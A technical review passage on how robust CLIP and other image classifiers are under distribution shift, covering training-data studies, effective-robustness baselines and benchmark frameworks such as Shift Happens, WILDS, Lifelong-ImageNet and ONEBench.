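| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

The difference on ImageNet-A is the least informative because the set contains only photographs that two ResNet-50s misclassified, and a ResNet-101 is a larger version of the same network. The difference on ImageNetV2 is the smallest but in some ways the most impressive. Almost no earlier model had beaten the trend there by more than about two points, and familiarity with drawings can't explain the gain because the set consists of ordinary Flickr photographs.

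OpenAI suggested that ImageNet-trained models do badly on shifted sets because their training in effect prepares them only for ImageNet's own test. To check this, Radford and colleagues fitted a new last layer to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's training labels. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNetV2, but fell on the other four sets in the table, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R). The new layer had apparently learned something specific to ImageNet, perhaps which pictures its annotators accepted for each class, and this helped on ImageNetV2 because its makers had copied ImageNet's procedure.

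The extra training raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to 85.4%, which also raised the accuracy expected of it on shifted images, so most of its effective robustness disappeared. But the training didn't remove much of CLIP's ability to classify sketches, and CLIP was still more than twice as accurate on them as the ResNet-101.

Other results suggest that this knowledge depends on what CLIP was trained on. CLIP reads text in images quite well, yet it recognised only 88% of handwritten digits in a standard test on which people score 99.75%. OpenAI gives this as an example of poor generalisation to images that the training data did not cover. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than comparable standard models, except on natural shifts.

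### Separating the images from the captions

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in at least five ways that could explain its robustness: it uses more training images, different training images, captions instead of class labels, text prompts and a contrastive loss. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), investigates which of these differences matter. It rules out the number of images because Taori and colleagues had found that this number does not affect effective robustness.

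Testing the effect of captions required images with both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr, so researchers retrieved their original titles, descriptions and tags to create ImageNet-Captions. It has 463,622 training photographs, and the text mentions the class for 94% of them. The researchers trained CLIP models on the photographs and text, and ordinary classifiers with the same image network on the photographs and class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend on the shifted sets, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Giving the new CLIP models the text network from OpenAI's trained model raised their accuracy but not their effective robustness.

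The next experiment used web images but little of their text. YFCC-15M contains 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. Fang and colleagues started from a network trained with SimCLR on these images without their text. They then labeled each image whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, which left 1.7 million images for training a classifier.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on the shifted sets |
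|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all the captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels found by matching words | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model came close to CLIP on both measures, although it used no language model and labels for only 11% of the images.

Prompts and the contrastive loss made little difference to effective robustness. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred combinations of prompts, some with random words around the class name. Certain prompts increased effective robustness, but they did so by lowering accuracy everywhere, and the gain was only what mixing random guesses into CLIP's answers would produce. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses, including SimCLR's, had little or no effective robustness.

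Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the images it was trained on. In their view, captions help indirectly, by letting researchers use varied images that nobody has labelled. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same pattern in existing models. CLIP models trained on any of several web collections were robust, but those trained on ImageNet-Captions were not.

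### The argument that captions matter too

The CLIP model that Fang and colleagues trained on ImageNet-Captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. A difference between training methods could be hard to see at such low accuracy, or could change as models improve. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) raised this objection in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* and found that the result depends on the training images. Ordinary classifiers with labels taken from the captions were sometimes more robust than CLIP models when trained on LAION, but always less robust when trained on YFCC.

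One of their comparisons used about two million YFCC images in three ways.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on the shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, random images | 11.9% | 5.4% |
| CLIP, images whose captions name a class | 16.7% | 10.8% |
| Ordinary classifier, the same selected images | 15.1% | 8.4% |

Switching from labels to full captions helped somewhat on the selected images, but selecting those images helped CLIP more. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the loss function and the data filtering method affect each other, and that better captions can make a model more robust. They also cite a study by Santurkar and colleagues in which models trained on captions transferred to new tasks better than SimCLR models, provided the training set was large enough and the captions were descriptive and consistent.

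Even so, captions don't seem to be necessary. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on 2.4 million labelled images. On a task with 100 ImageNet classes, its average accuracy on four shifted sets was comparable to a CLIP ResNet-50's after training on 400 million images. The smaller collection was made for those 100 classes and included images from LAION, so it probably contained some renditions. This result fits the view that the kind of image matters most, but doesn't show which kinds matter.

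### Removing the closest training images

If CLIP does well on sketches because its training set contains nearly identical ones, removing them should lower its score. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this with LAION-400M, a public collection similar to OpenAI's private one. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those with nothing similar. But the duplicated sketches may also show common, easily recognised things, so this comparison can't establish that the duplicates caused the difference.

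The team therefore took a version of LAION without duplicates, about 200 million images, removed the images most similar to the test sets, added ImageNet's training images, and trained CLIP again. They measured similarity by the cosine between two images' vectors in an existing CLIP model, which reflects both content and style. For each test image, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest image in ImageNet's training set. If the closest ImageNet image to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, for example, they removed a LAION image at 0.7 but could keep one at 0.5. Each test image's closest match in the reduced collection was then exactly as similar to it as its closest match in ImageNet.

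| Training images | Removed | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet | A | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 68.7% | 59.7% | 44.0% | 23.3% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| Without those closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 59.5% | 44.1% | 22.7% | 69.4% | 44.8% |
| Without those closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 59.6% | 45.1% | 23.4% | 69.5% | 46.9% |
| Without those closest to any of the six sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 58.6% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

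An ImageNet-trained model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP trained without the closest images still scored 44.8%, so those images account for only about five points of its 36-point advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches between training and test images cannot explain most of CLIP's performance, and suggested that the scale and variety of its training data help it learn features that generalise better.

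### Removing whole styles

That experiment left many sketches in the training data. In their later study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed renditions of any subject. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They set the classifiers to accept an image only at high confidence, so that 98% of the accepted images in a validation sample were classified correctly. The classifiers selected 57 million photographs (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition) from the 200 million images. Most images were in neither set, many because the strict setting also rejected more than half of all photographs.

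CLIP did much worse on renditions when trained only on LAION-Natural, averaging 17.8% accuracy on the cleaned test sets. Having fewer training images would lower accuracy on photographs too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that much of CLIP's success with renditions comes from training on them. They also trained CLIP on mixtures of photographs and renditions and found that learning from one style partly carries over to the other.

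The 17.8% may still be slightly too high. On a separate test sample, 95% of the images the classifier accepted as photographs were photographs. At an error rate of 2 to 5%, LAION-Natural would contain one to three million images that are not photographs, some of them renditions.

### Why the two removals lead to different conclusions

The later study also ran its classifiers on the reduced collection from the earlier study. Under the strict setting, renditions made up at least 7.9% of the original 200 million images (about 16 million) and at least 6.4% of the reduced collection (about 12 million). Under a looser setting, the counts were about 28 million and 22 million. The earlier study's removal had therefore left at least three-quarters of the renditions in place.

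Suppose a test image is a sketch of a dog. The first removal takes out the dog sketches most similar to it, but leaves sketches of cats, horses and chairs, and probably some less similar dogs. CLIP can still learn how pencil lines represent fur and outlines from these sketches, and what dogs look like from photographs. The second removal takes out nearly all the sketches, so CLIP has to recognise the dog after training on almost no drawings.

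The two results are compatible because CLIP needs training images in the same style as a test image, but not close matches to it. It therefore does more than memorise, but a high score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch is poor evidence that it could handle a style missing from its training data.

Neither experiment is very informative about the other natural sets. Removing the images closest to ObjectNet or ImageNet-A took out fewer than 300,000 images and changed accuracy by less than a point. Removing a whole category would be a stricter test, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that ImageNet-A has no clear style that a classifier could identify. The same is probably true of ObjectNet, since household objects photographed at odd angles would be hard to define as a category and remove from web data.

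### Effective robustness with different training data

Effective robustness depends on a baseline, and ImageNet accuracy is a natural baseline only for models trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that using a different baseline can reverse the ranking of models.

| Model trained on | ImageNet test images | YFCC test images | ImageNetV2 |
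|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62% | 45% | 50% |
| YFCC | 55% | 55% | 50% |

The YFCC model looks more robust when the baseline is ImageNet accuracy, because it loses five points on ImageNetV2 and the ImageNet model loses 12. The ranking reverses when the baseline is accuracy on the YFCC images, because the ImageNet model then gains five points and the YFCC model loses five. Each model has an advantage on test images like its own training data, which raises its expected score on the shifted set. Shi and colleagues found this reversal with 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 trained on YFCC.

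They propose using both baselines at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two standard test sets, its expected accuracy on the shifted set is β(x, y), where

logit(β(x, y)) = a × logit(x) + b × logit(y) + c

The values of a, b and c are fitted to many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two collections. The trend line becomes a plane, and a model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy lies above or below that plane.

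In a test of 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both, the ImageNet models seemed 3.9 points more robust than expected on CIFAR-10.2, a newer version of CIFAR-10, when CIFAR-10 accuracy was the only baseline. When ImageNet accuracy was added as a second baseline, the advantage fell to 0.6 points. Shi and colleagues report that the gains of CLIP-like models also shrink when more than one baseline is used.

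The measure assumes that both standard test sets are much closer to all the training data than the shifted set is. This is reasonable when the shifted set is ImageNetV2 and one of the standard sets is YFCC, but less so for ImageNet-Sketch and LAION, because LAION includes many renditions. If the LAION test images contain sketches, a model's accuracy on them already reflects its skill with sketches, and including them in the baseline removes that skill from its effective robustness. A value near zero then means that the model's score on sketches is about what we would expect given its training data. The model may still recognise sketches better than an ImageNet classifier does.

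The labels of the web test sets are also less reliable than ImageNet's, because Shi and colleagues generated them automatically by matching captions with class names.

### Scores on the natural sets

The next table gives scores for several versions of CLIP. Huang and colleagues published the ViT-B/16 results in 2026, but the model dates from 2021, so current image encoders can do better. Three rows report results with test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model's predictions using the unlabelled test images. ZERO takes a vote over altered copies of each image, TPS shifts the vector of each class prompt, and OnZeta estimates how common each class is from earlier predictions.

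| Model | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet | A | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's training data | 63.4% | 56.0% | 44.1% | 31.4% | 69.2% | 42.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 62.9% | 55.1% | 43.9% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 49.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 66.7% | 60.9% | – | 47.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 with ZERO | 68.9% | 63.3% | – | 56.1% | 76.7% | 47.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 with TPS | 70.3% | 64.0% | – | 58.4% | 79.3% | 50.3% |
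| CLIP ViT-B/16 with OnZeta | 71.1% | 63.3% | – | 48.6% | 75.5% | 52.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, larger images | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% | 77.1% | 88.9% | 60.2% |

Differences of a point or two in accuracy between studies mean little, because the studies set up their tests differently. Some use one prompt per class and others average over dozens, and Fang and colleagues found that this choice can change accuracy substantially. The ViT-L/14 takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, while the smaller models take 224 × 224. Radford and colleagues also gained 2.3 points on ObjectNet by using the dataset's own object names instead of ImageNet's.

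The columns also cover different sets of classes. The ViT-B/16 scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, but ImageNet-R has only 200 clearly distinct classes, so the higher score doesn't mean renditions are easier than photographs.

### Which sets still separate models

The models in the first two rows of the table have the same design and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. The one trained on LAION is seven points better on sketches and four points better on ImageNet-R, but ten points worse on ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the two models score within a point of each other. Scores on sketches, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A therefore depend partly on what the training data contains, so these test sets are poor for comparing the robustness of training methods unless the methods use the same images.

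ImageNetV2 separates web-trained models only slightly better than ImageNet does. From the smallest CLIP model to the largest, accuracy rises by 13 points on ImageNet and 14 on ImageNetV2, compared with 28 on ObjectNet and 46 on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R leaves less room for improvement, since CLIP had already reached 88.9% in 2021. ImageNet-Sketch had more room, with a best score of 60.2% in the table, but at least some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels and from breeds and species that look alike in a drawing.

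Accuracy varies most between models on ImageNet-A, but partly for reasons unrelated to unusual objects. ZERO, which leaves the model unchanged, raised accuracy by eight points on ImageNet-A and by less than two on sketches. The altered copies it uses include different crops, so the gain may come from finding objects that are small or off-centre, as with the enlarged photographs that Taesiri and colleagues gave to a ResNet-50.

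ObjectNet seems the most useful of the five for comparing web-trained models. Their scores on it vary widely, and they changed little when the training collection was changed or similar images were removed. However, these comparisons involve only a few CLIP models, and newer encoders may already have similar scores on it. Li and colleagues found that the scores of nine models trained on two billion LAION images had a standard deviation of only about ten points on older shifted sets, compared with 27 on LAION-C, whose distortions are rare on the web.

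## Benchmark frameworks that accept new test sets

A test set becomes less informative as models improve, or once similar images appear in their training data, so researchers keep making new ones. A benchmark framework is software, often with a public leaderboard, that runs many models on many test sets in the same way. Some frameworks let other researchers add test sets, which is useful only if readers can compare scores on the new and old sets.

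### What has to stay fixed

The same photographs can produce different scores if researchers store or prepare them differently. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets with shifts that occur in practice, including iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs. The WILDS software at first shrank each photograph to 224 × 224 pixels, which made some animals very small. According to the release notes up to *v2.0.0*, switching to 448 × 448 pixels raised accuracy across the board. A benchmark framework therefore has to keep both the image files and the preprocessing (resizing and cropping before classification) constant.

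A framework also has to publish which answers count as correct for each image, because the number of classes is not enough. *ODP-Bench*, a 2025 collection of test sets, lists ObjectNet with 313 classes and 18,574 images, but those images belong to only the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The choice of images can also differ. *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues, 2024) lists ObjectNet with 18,514 images, 60 fewer, possibly because it leaves out duplicates. A version number tied to an exact list of files would identify the images used.

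The metric can matter even more. Koh and colleagues describe a satellite image classifier that is 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa. They report accuracy in the worst region, but averaging over all images would give the same classifier a much higher score. The baseline has to use the same metric and the same classes.

Finally, the licence has to let other people keep and use the images. Researchers could keep copies of StreetView StoreFronts for only 30 days, so it could not be part of a lasting framework.

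### Packaging a set for Shift Happens

Shift Happens began as a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2022. In *Shift happens*, the organisers Zimmermann, Bitterwolf and colleagues argued that accuracy on sets such as ImageNet-C and ObjectNet follows ImageNet accuracy too closely, so the field needed sets that test something else. They invited researchers to contribute such sets and planned to combine them in one Python package.

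In this package, a "task" is a test set together with the rule for scoring it. Shift Happens' documentation, *Welcome to the API docs of the ShiftHappens benchmark!*, requires contributors to write the functions `setup`, which downloads and prepares the images, and `_evaluate`, which runs a model on them and calculates the scores. This sketch adds an imaginary test set of objects photographed from above. It omits the imports, and `load_images` stands for the contributor's own download code.

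```python
@register_task(name="Objects from above",
               relative_data_folder="from_above")
@dataclasses.dataclass
class ObjectsFromAbove(Task, LabelTaskMixin):
    def setup(self):
        self.images, self.labels = load_images(self.data_root)

    def _evaluate(self, model):
        loader = DataLoader(self.images, max_batch_size=None)
        wanted = PredictionTargets(class_labels=True)
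        top1 = np.concatenate([batch.class_labels[:, 0]
                               for batch in model.predict(loader, wanted)])
        shifted = (top1 == self.labels).mean()

        # ImageNet accuracy on the same classes
        truth = load_imagenet_targets()
        same = np.isin(truth, self.labels)
        answers = model.imagenet_validation_result.class_labels[:, 0]
        standard = (answers[same] == truth[same]).mean()

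        return TaskResult(accuracy=shifted, gap=standard - shifted,
                          summary_metrics={Metric.Robustness: "accuracy"})
```

The first lines register the task under a name and give it a folder for its data. `LabelTaskMixin` declares that the task needs predicted labels from the model. A task can also declare that it needs confidences for all 1,000 classes, uncertainties, a score for how likely an image is to show an unknown class, or the model's internal features. For example, a task that tests calibration needs confidences because it checks whether a model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

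Shift Happens skips a task and returns no score if the model cannot supply the labels, confidences or features that the task needs. *Source code for shifthappens.tasks.base* contains no such check for uncertainties or unknown-class scores, so tasks that use these need their own check.

Labels follow PyTorch's ordering of the ImageNet classes. `class_labels[:, 0]` selects the model's top prediction for each image. The code that connects a model to the package also preprocesses the images, so each model can receive them in the form it was designed for. But two people who connect the same model with different cropping may get different scores.

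The middle part of the sketch calculates the baseline from the model's answers on ImageNet's validation images. The package runs each model on these images once and stores the answers in a folder named after the model's Python class. Someone who retrains a network and keeps the class name could get the old network's baseline, unless they tell the package to overwrite the stored answers.

### Adaptation, variants and reporting

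A task can also give a model the unlabelled test images in advance so the model can adapt to them. The ImageNet-R example in the documentation does this. Adaptation can change scores a lot, as it did for CLIP on ImageNet-A, so a report should state which models adapted.

A contributor can define several variants of a task by listing the allowed values of a setting, such as five strengths of blur. The package creates a separately named task for each value, or for each combination of values if there are several settings.

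The result can contain any number of metrics, but the contributor must mark at least one as a summary and assign it to a category, such as robustness or calibration. The package averages results over tasks by category. In the sketch, accuracy counts towards the robustness average, and the gap appears only as extra information.

### Review, contributions and maintenance

The Shift Happens *Call for Submissions* asked contributors for a two-to-four-page report, sample images, and code showing how the test would work. The report had to explain how they collected the images, how to interpret the scores, and how existing models performed. Review was double-blind.

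Reviewers for the Shift Happens workshop judged whether the labels were correct and whether the test was new and difficult for current models. For large sets, they planned to check random images and the worst mistakes of some models. The second check is useful because wrong labels are especially common among images that classifiers get wrong. However, reviewers had little time for either check. According to its home page, the workshop closed regular submissions on 3 June and announced its decisions on 13 June, but contributors had until 1 July to supply the final images, so reviewers could accept a set before it was complete.

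The project also had a licence rule. Shift Happens refused any dataset without an explicit licence and required at least free use for research.

The workshop programme lists 16 contributions. They include ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing, ImageNet-D (DomainNet), the distance-based 3D corruptions, the planned extension of ObjectNet, and OOD-CV, whose photographs are sorted by conditions such as weather. The others include MetaShift, which tests classifiers on objects in different contexts, CCC, whose corruptions change continuously, and ImageNet-Patch, which adds patches designed to mislead classifiers. Another is a proposal to judge classifiers by the classes they handle worst, which needs no new images.

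Some benchmarks cover shifts other than covariate shift. In *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, Vaze (2022) took classes from the full ImageNet collection outside the usual 1,000 and divided them into easy and hard groups by how close they are in meaning to the known classes. In *Wild-Time*, Yao (2022) presented seven datasets that change over time and found an average performance drop of 21%.

The organisers promised to include every accepted submission in the Shift Happens package, but the project now appears dormant. In November 2024, the Python Package Index still offered only a pre-release, version 0.0.1a0, with a description of what people would be able to do after the workshop. Researchers who want one of the contributed sets will probably have to get it from its creators.

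### WILDS and the measured drop

WILDS has stricter entry requirements. A dataset's shift must come from a real application, the training data must offer some way to learn to cope with it, and the shift must cause a large drop in performance. Six of the ten datasets contain images, and the other four contain molecules, online comments, product reviews and computer code.

Unlike the ImageNet test sets, each WILDS dataset has its own training set, which allows a better baseline. A model trained to find wheat heads in European fields might do worse in North America because of the distribution shift, or because North American fields are harder, for example if the plants grow closer together. To separate the two explanations, Koh and colleagues train a second model on images from both continents and test both models on the same North American fields. If the second model does much better, the shift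 caused the first model's drop in performance.

This requires enough labelled images from the new setting, which some datasets lacked. For those, they compared performance on new images from the training setting with performance in the shifted setting. The table shows the six image datasets. Scores are percentages, except for wealth estimation, where they are correlations.

| Dataset | What changes | Baseline score | Shifted score | Same test images for both? |
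|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal species | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 | No |
| Camelyon17, tumours | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | No |
| RxRx1, cells with altered genes | Batch of experiments | 39.8 | 29.9 | Yes |
| GlobalWheat, wheat heads | Place and time | 63.3 | 49.6 | Yes |
| FMoW, land use from satellites | Year, scored on the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | Yes |
| PovertyMap, wealth from satellites | Country, scored on the worse of urban and rural areas | 0.60 | 0.45 | Yes |

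The difference in test images matters less for iWildCam, because Koh and colleagues divided its 323 cameras at random. Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, so part of its 23-point drop could come from harder slides at the test hospital.

Koh and colleagues also describe datasets that they left out. They found that accuracy on New York police stop-and-search records differed greatly between groups, but not because of distribution shift. Models showed no large drop in performance across driving scenes from different places. In a genetics dataset, no model did well on all cell types even when trained on them, so the dataset was a poor test of shift.

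WILDS selected datasets on which the shift substantially reduced performance, so its average drop overestimates the effect of a typical shift in practice. Shift Happens has the same problem, since its reviewers favoured tests that some current models failed. Koh and colleagues at least published the datasets they rejected from WILDS, which gives readers examples of shifts that do little harm.

### Fixed splits and version numbers

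WILDS fixes which images belong to the training, validation and test sets. Developers choose their settings on a validation set that has its own distribution shift, such as photographs from cameras used in neither the training nor the test set. They use the test set only for the final evaluation.

Fixed splits sometimes need correcting. In the first version of iWildCam, photographs taken by the same camera within seconds of each other could be split between the training set and the unshifted test set, which made the baseline too easy. The second version keeps all of a camera's photographs from one day together. It also leaves out indoor pictures and labels such as "unknown", and divides the cameras differently. These changes removed 20 classes and added 16, for a total of 182, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

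WILDS numbers the versions of each dataset separately from those of its package. iWildCam 2.0 came with package version 1.1, while package version 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight datasets and left all the labelled data unchanged. The label "WILDS 2.0" alone therefore does not identify which version of iWildCam a paper used. Because developers could now use unlabelled data, WILDS gave methods that do so a separate leaderboard track.

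WILDS started with seven datasets in December 2020 (Sagawa, 2020, *WILDS v1.0 Release*) and had ten by July 2021. People can propose more by email. In April 2025, however, the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to the WILDS code as January 2024.

### Rules for the models

A leaderboard can also restrict which models may enter. For a challenge based on OOD-CV, the ECCV 2022 OOD workshop fixed the training data and required winners to share their code so the organisers could check that they had used no other data. It also ranked only models whose accuracy on ordinary test images was below a set limit.

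Like effective robustness, the limit is meant to stop a model from winning just because it is more accurate in general. But it also excludes models that are better on both kinds of image. An entrant whose model slightly exceeded the limit on ordinary photographs would have had to reduce its accuracy on them to qualify.

*ODP-Bench* compares methods for predicting a model's accuracy without labels. It supplies 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets, 27 of them image datasets, so that every method is tested on the same models and data. The datasets include ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, six from WILDS, and collections such as PACS and DomainNet.

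Only four of the 29 sets consist of corruptions, although earlier studies of these prediction methods relied heavily on such sets. The broader collection led to a different conclusion, that most of the ten methods worked well on corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. A collection like this helps in comparing image classifiers in the same way as the 204 models tested by Taori and colleagues, because researchers can immediately check whether many existing models follow the usual trend on a new test set.

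### Lifelong-ImageNet and a growing pool

Each new set adds to the computation needed for testing, because every model has to classify every image. Prabhu and colleagues combined 12 sources, including ImageNet itself and most of its well-known offshoots, into a pool of 1,986,310 images called Lifelong-ImageNet. Their method, Sort & Search, tests a new model on only a small part of the pool.

The method first sorts the images by how many earlier models classified them correctly. It then tests the new model on images spaced evenly through this order and looks for the best point to divide the pool. It predicts that the model will get every image before this point right and every image after it wrong.

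Suppose the pool has 20 images, ranked from easiest (1) to hardest (20), and we test a new model on five of them. We add one to a running total for each correct answer and subtract one for each wrong answer.

| Image | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Running total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The total is highest at image 16, so the method predicts that the model gets images 1 to 16 right and 17 to 20 wrong. That prediction contradicts only one of the five answers, the one for image 8, and any other dividing point would contradict at least two.

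The method predicts 80% accuracy, although the model got only 60% of the tested images right. It chooses the dividing point that minimises mistakes about individual images, which can distort the overall accuracy. If a model's accuracy fell steadily from 90% on the easiest images to 60% on the hardest, the model would be more likely right than wrong on every image. With enough tested images, the method would then place the dividing point after the hardest image and predict 100% accuracy, when the true figure is about 75%. The share of tested images that the model got right would be a safer estimate of overall accuracy. With 2,048 tested images, chance shifts that share by only about two points.

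Prabhu and colleagues care about individual images because an overall figure can hide bad predictions. If a model gets only the last three of six images right, a method that predicts success on only the first three gets the total right but every image wrong.

### Savings and errors

Prabhu and colleagues sorted the pool using 50 models and tested the method on 117 others. Testing each model on 2,048 images instead of the whole pool reduces the work by a factor of about 970. They report that the time needed for Lifelong-ImageNet and a similar pool of CIFAR-10 images together fell from 180 days to 5 hours on one graphics card.

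These savings exclude the computation needed to run the first 50 models on every image. If a researcher had to run those 50 models first, the total computation for all 167 models would fall by a factor of only about 3.3, though the saving would grow with each additional model.

With just 100 tested images, the method mispredicted 15 to 17% of the individual results. The most accurate models classified about 70% of the pool correctly, so always predicting "correct" for them would have been wrong about 30% of the time. Testing more images helps only up to a point, because beyond 100 to 1,000 images, almost all the remaining error came from differences between models in which images were hard to classify.

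That disagreement could be much larger for new kinds of model. CLIP was far ahead of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A but behind it on ImageNet-Hard, so ranking these images by difficulty for one model would poorly predict the other's results. Prabhu and colleagues found no separate groups of models with opposite difficulty rankings, but most of their 167 models were ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

The method also ranks models poorly. On the CIFAR-10 pool, its ranking of 25,250 networks had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true ranking, which means it put roughly two-thirds of the pairs in the right order. Prabhu and colleagues consider this high enough for practical use, though it may only be enough to discard poor models, not to choose between the best ones.

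To add a new image, the method swaps the roles of images and models. It sorts the models by accuracy, tests the image on a few of them, and predicts which others will classify it correctly. On the CIFAR-10 pool, testing an image on 64 of the 31,250 networks was enough to keep the prediction error below 15%. This makes it practical to add images, but Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that neither pool is growing yet.

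### What fills the pool

ImageNet-C makes up 45% of Lifelong-ImageNet, and LaionNet, drawn from the LAION web images, makes up 34%. ImageNet-A makes up only 0.4%, so a ten-point gain on it would raise a model's score on the whole pool by 0.04 points. LaionNet is a doubtful test for models trained on LAION. Prabhu and colleagues list LaionNet's licence as unknown, so it would not have qualified for Shift Happens.

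### ONEBench and rankings

A growing pool of test images has gaps in its results, because nobody runs every old model on every new image. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) pools questions from existing benchmarks, ranks the models tested on each question, and combines those rankings. It covers language models and models that answer questions about images, not ordinary classifiers, but the same approach could work for any image that some models get right and others get wrong.

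To combine the votes, they use the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each model a strength γ. The probability that a question ranks A above B and B above C is

γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B + γ_C) × γ_B / (γ_B + γ_C)

With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, this is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. The program finds the strengths that make the observed rankings most probable. A question that only A and C have answered still gives information about those two, so missing results do not count as failures.

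Ghosh and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with those based on average scores. For two benchmarks of language models, the Kendall correlations were 0.88 and 0.99. For two benchmarks of models that take images, they were 0.80 and 0.64. At 0.64, the two rankings put 82% of model pairs in the same order. Removing 95% of the results changed the rankings little.

Rankings, however, ignore the size of a difference. The Plackett–Luce model can also rank A above B in each of two collections but below B when the collections are combined. Ghosh and colleagues report that this was not a problem in their tests.

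### When the list of sets changes

An average can easily change the order of two models, as shown by the earlier comparison of CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on OpenAI's images with CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M.

| Sets in the average | OpenAI's images | LAION-400M | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R | 56.4% | 57.5% | LAION-400M |
| The same, plus ImageNet-A | 50.2% | 48.5% | OpenAI's images |
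| The same, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch | 48.6% | 48.7% | LAION-400M |

The ranking of the two models changes twice, although neither model has changed. Both averages also fall by eight or nine points from the first row to the last, which a reader could mistake for a loss of robustness.

Even with a fixed list, the result depends on how the framework combines the sets.

| Way of combining all five sets | OpenAI's images | LAION-400M |
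|---|---|---|
| Average of the five scores | 48.6% | 48.7% |
| Average after merging ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch into one score | 46.8% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy over all the images in one pool | 50.0% | 53.4% |
| Number of sets with the higher score | 3 | 2 |

Merging the two rendition sets makes sense because they test similar abilities and share some images. If they are kept separate, adding another set of sketches gives renditions more weight. Pooling all the images also gives renditions more weight, because the two rendition sets contain 69% of the images. Counting wins favours the model trained on OpenAI's images, but two of its three wins are by less than a point.

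No method of combining scores is right for every use, so a framework should publish the score for each set and let readers choose the weights. WILDS reports each dataset separately, which is nearly unavoidable because its metrics include accuracies, correlations and other measures. ONEBench lets users select questions by topic. Rankings based on 1,000 questions from one topic had an average correlation of 0.83 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.93 for rankings based on 1,000 random questions. The best model overall may therefore not be the best for a particular purpose.

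If a framework publishes an average across test sets, it should number each version of its list of sets and keep the old scores. When the maintainers add a set, they can run the existing models on it and publish each model's old and new averages. Readers can then see which changes in the ranking come from the new set and which come from new models.

Rules for removing sets are much less developed. WILDS plans to withdraw old versions of some datasets once a corrected version exists, but this doesn't cover a set that has become too easy or too familiar. ONEBench can drop individual questions that models may have seen in training, and each question has a permanent identifier, so researchers can still state which ones a test included. An image framework could do the same, and could also remove a set from the average once the differences between the best models are small enough to be explained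 by chance and label errors. The set's scores should stay available, because an old set can still show that a new model is worse at something earlier models could do.
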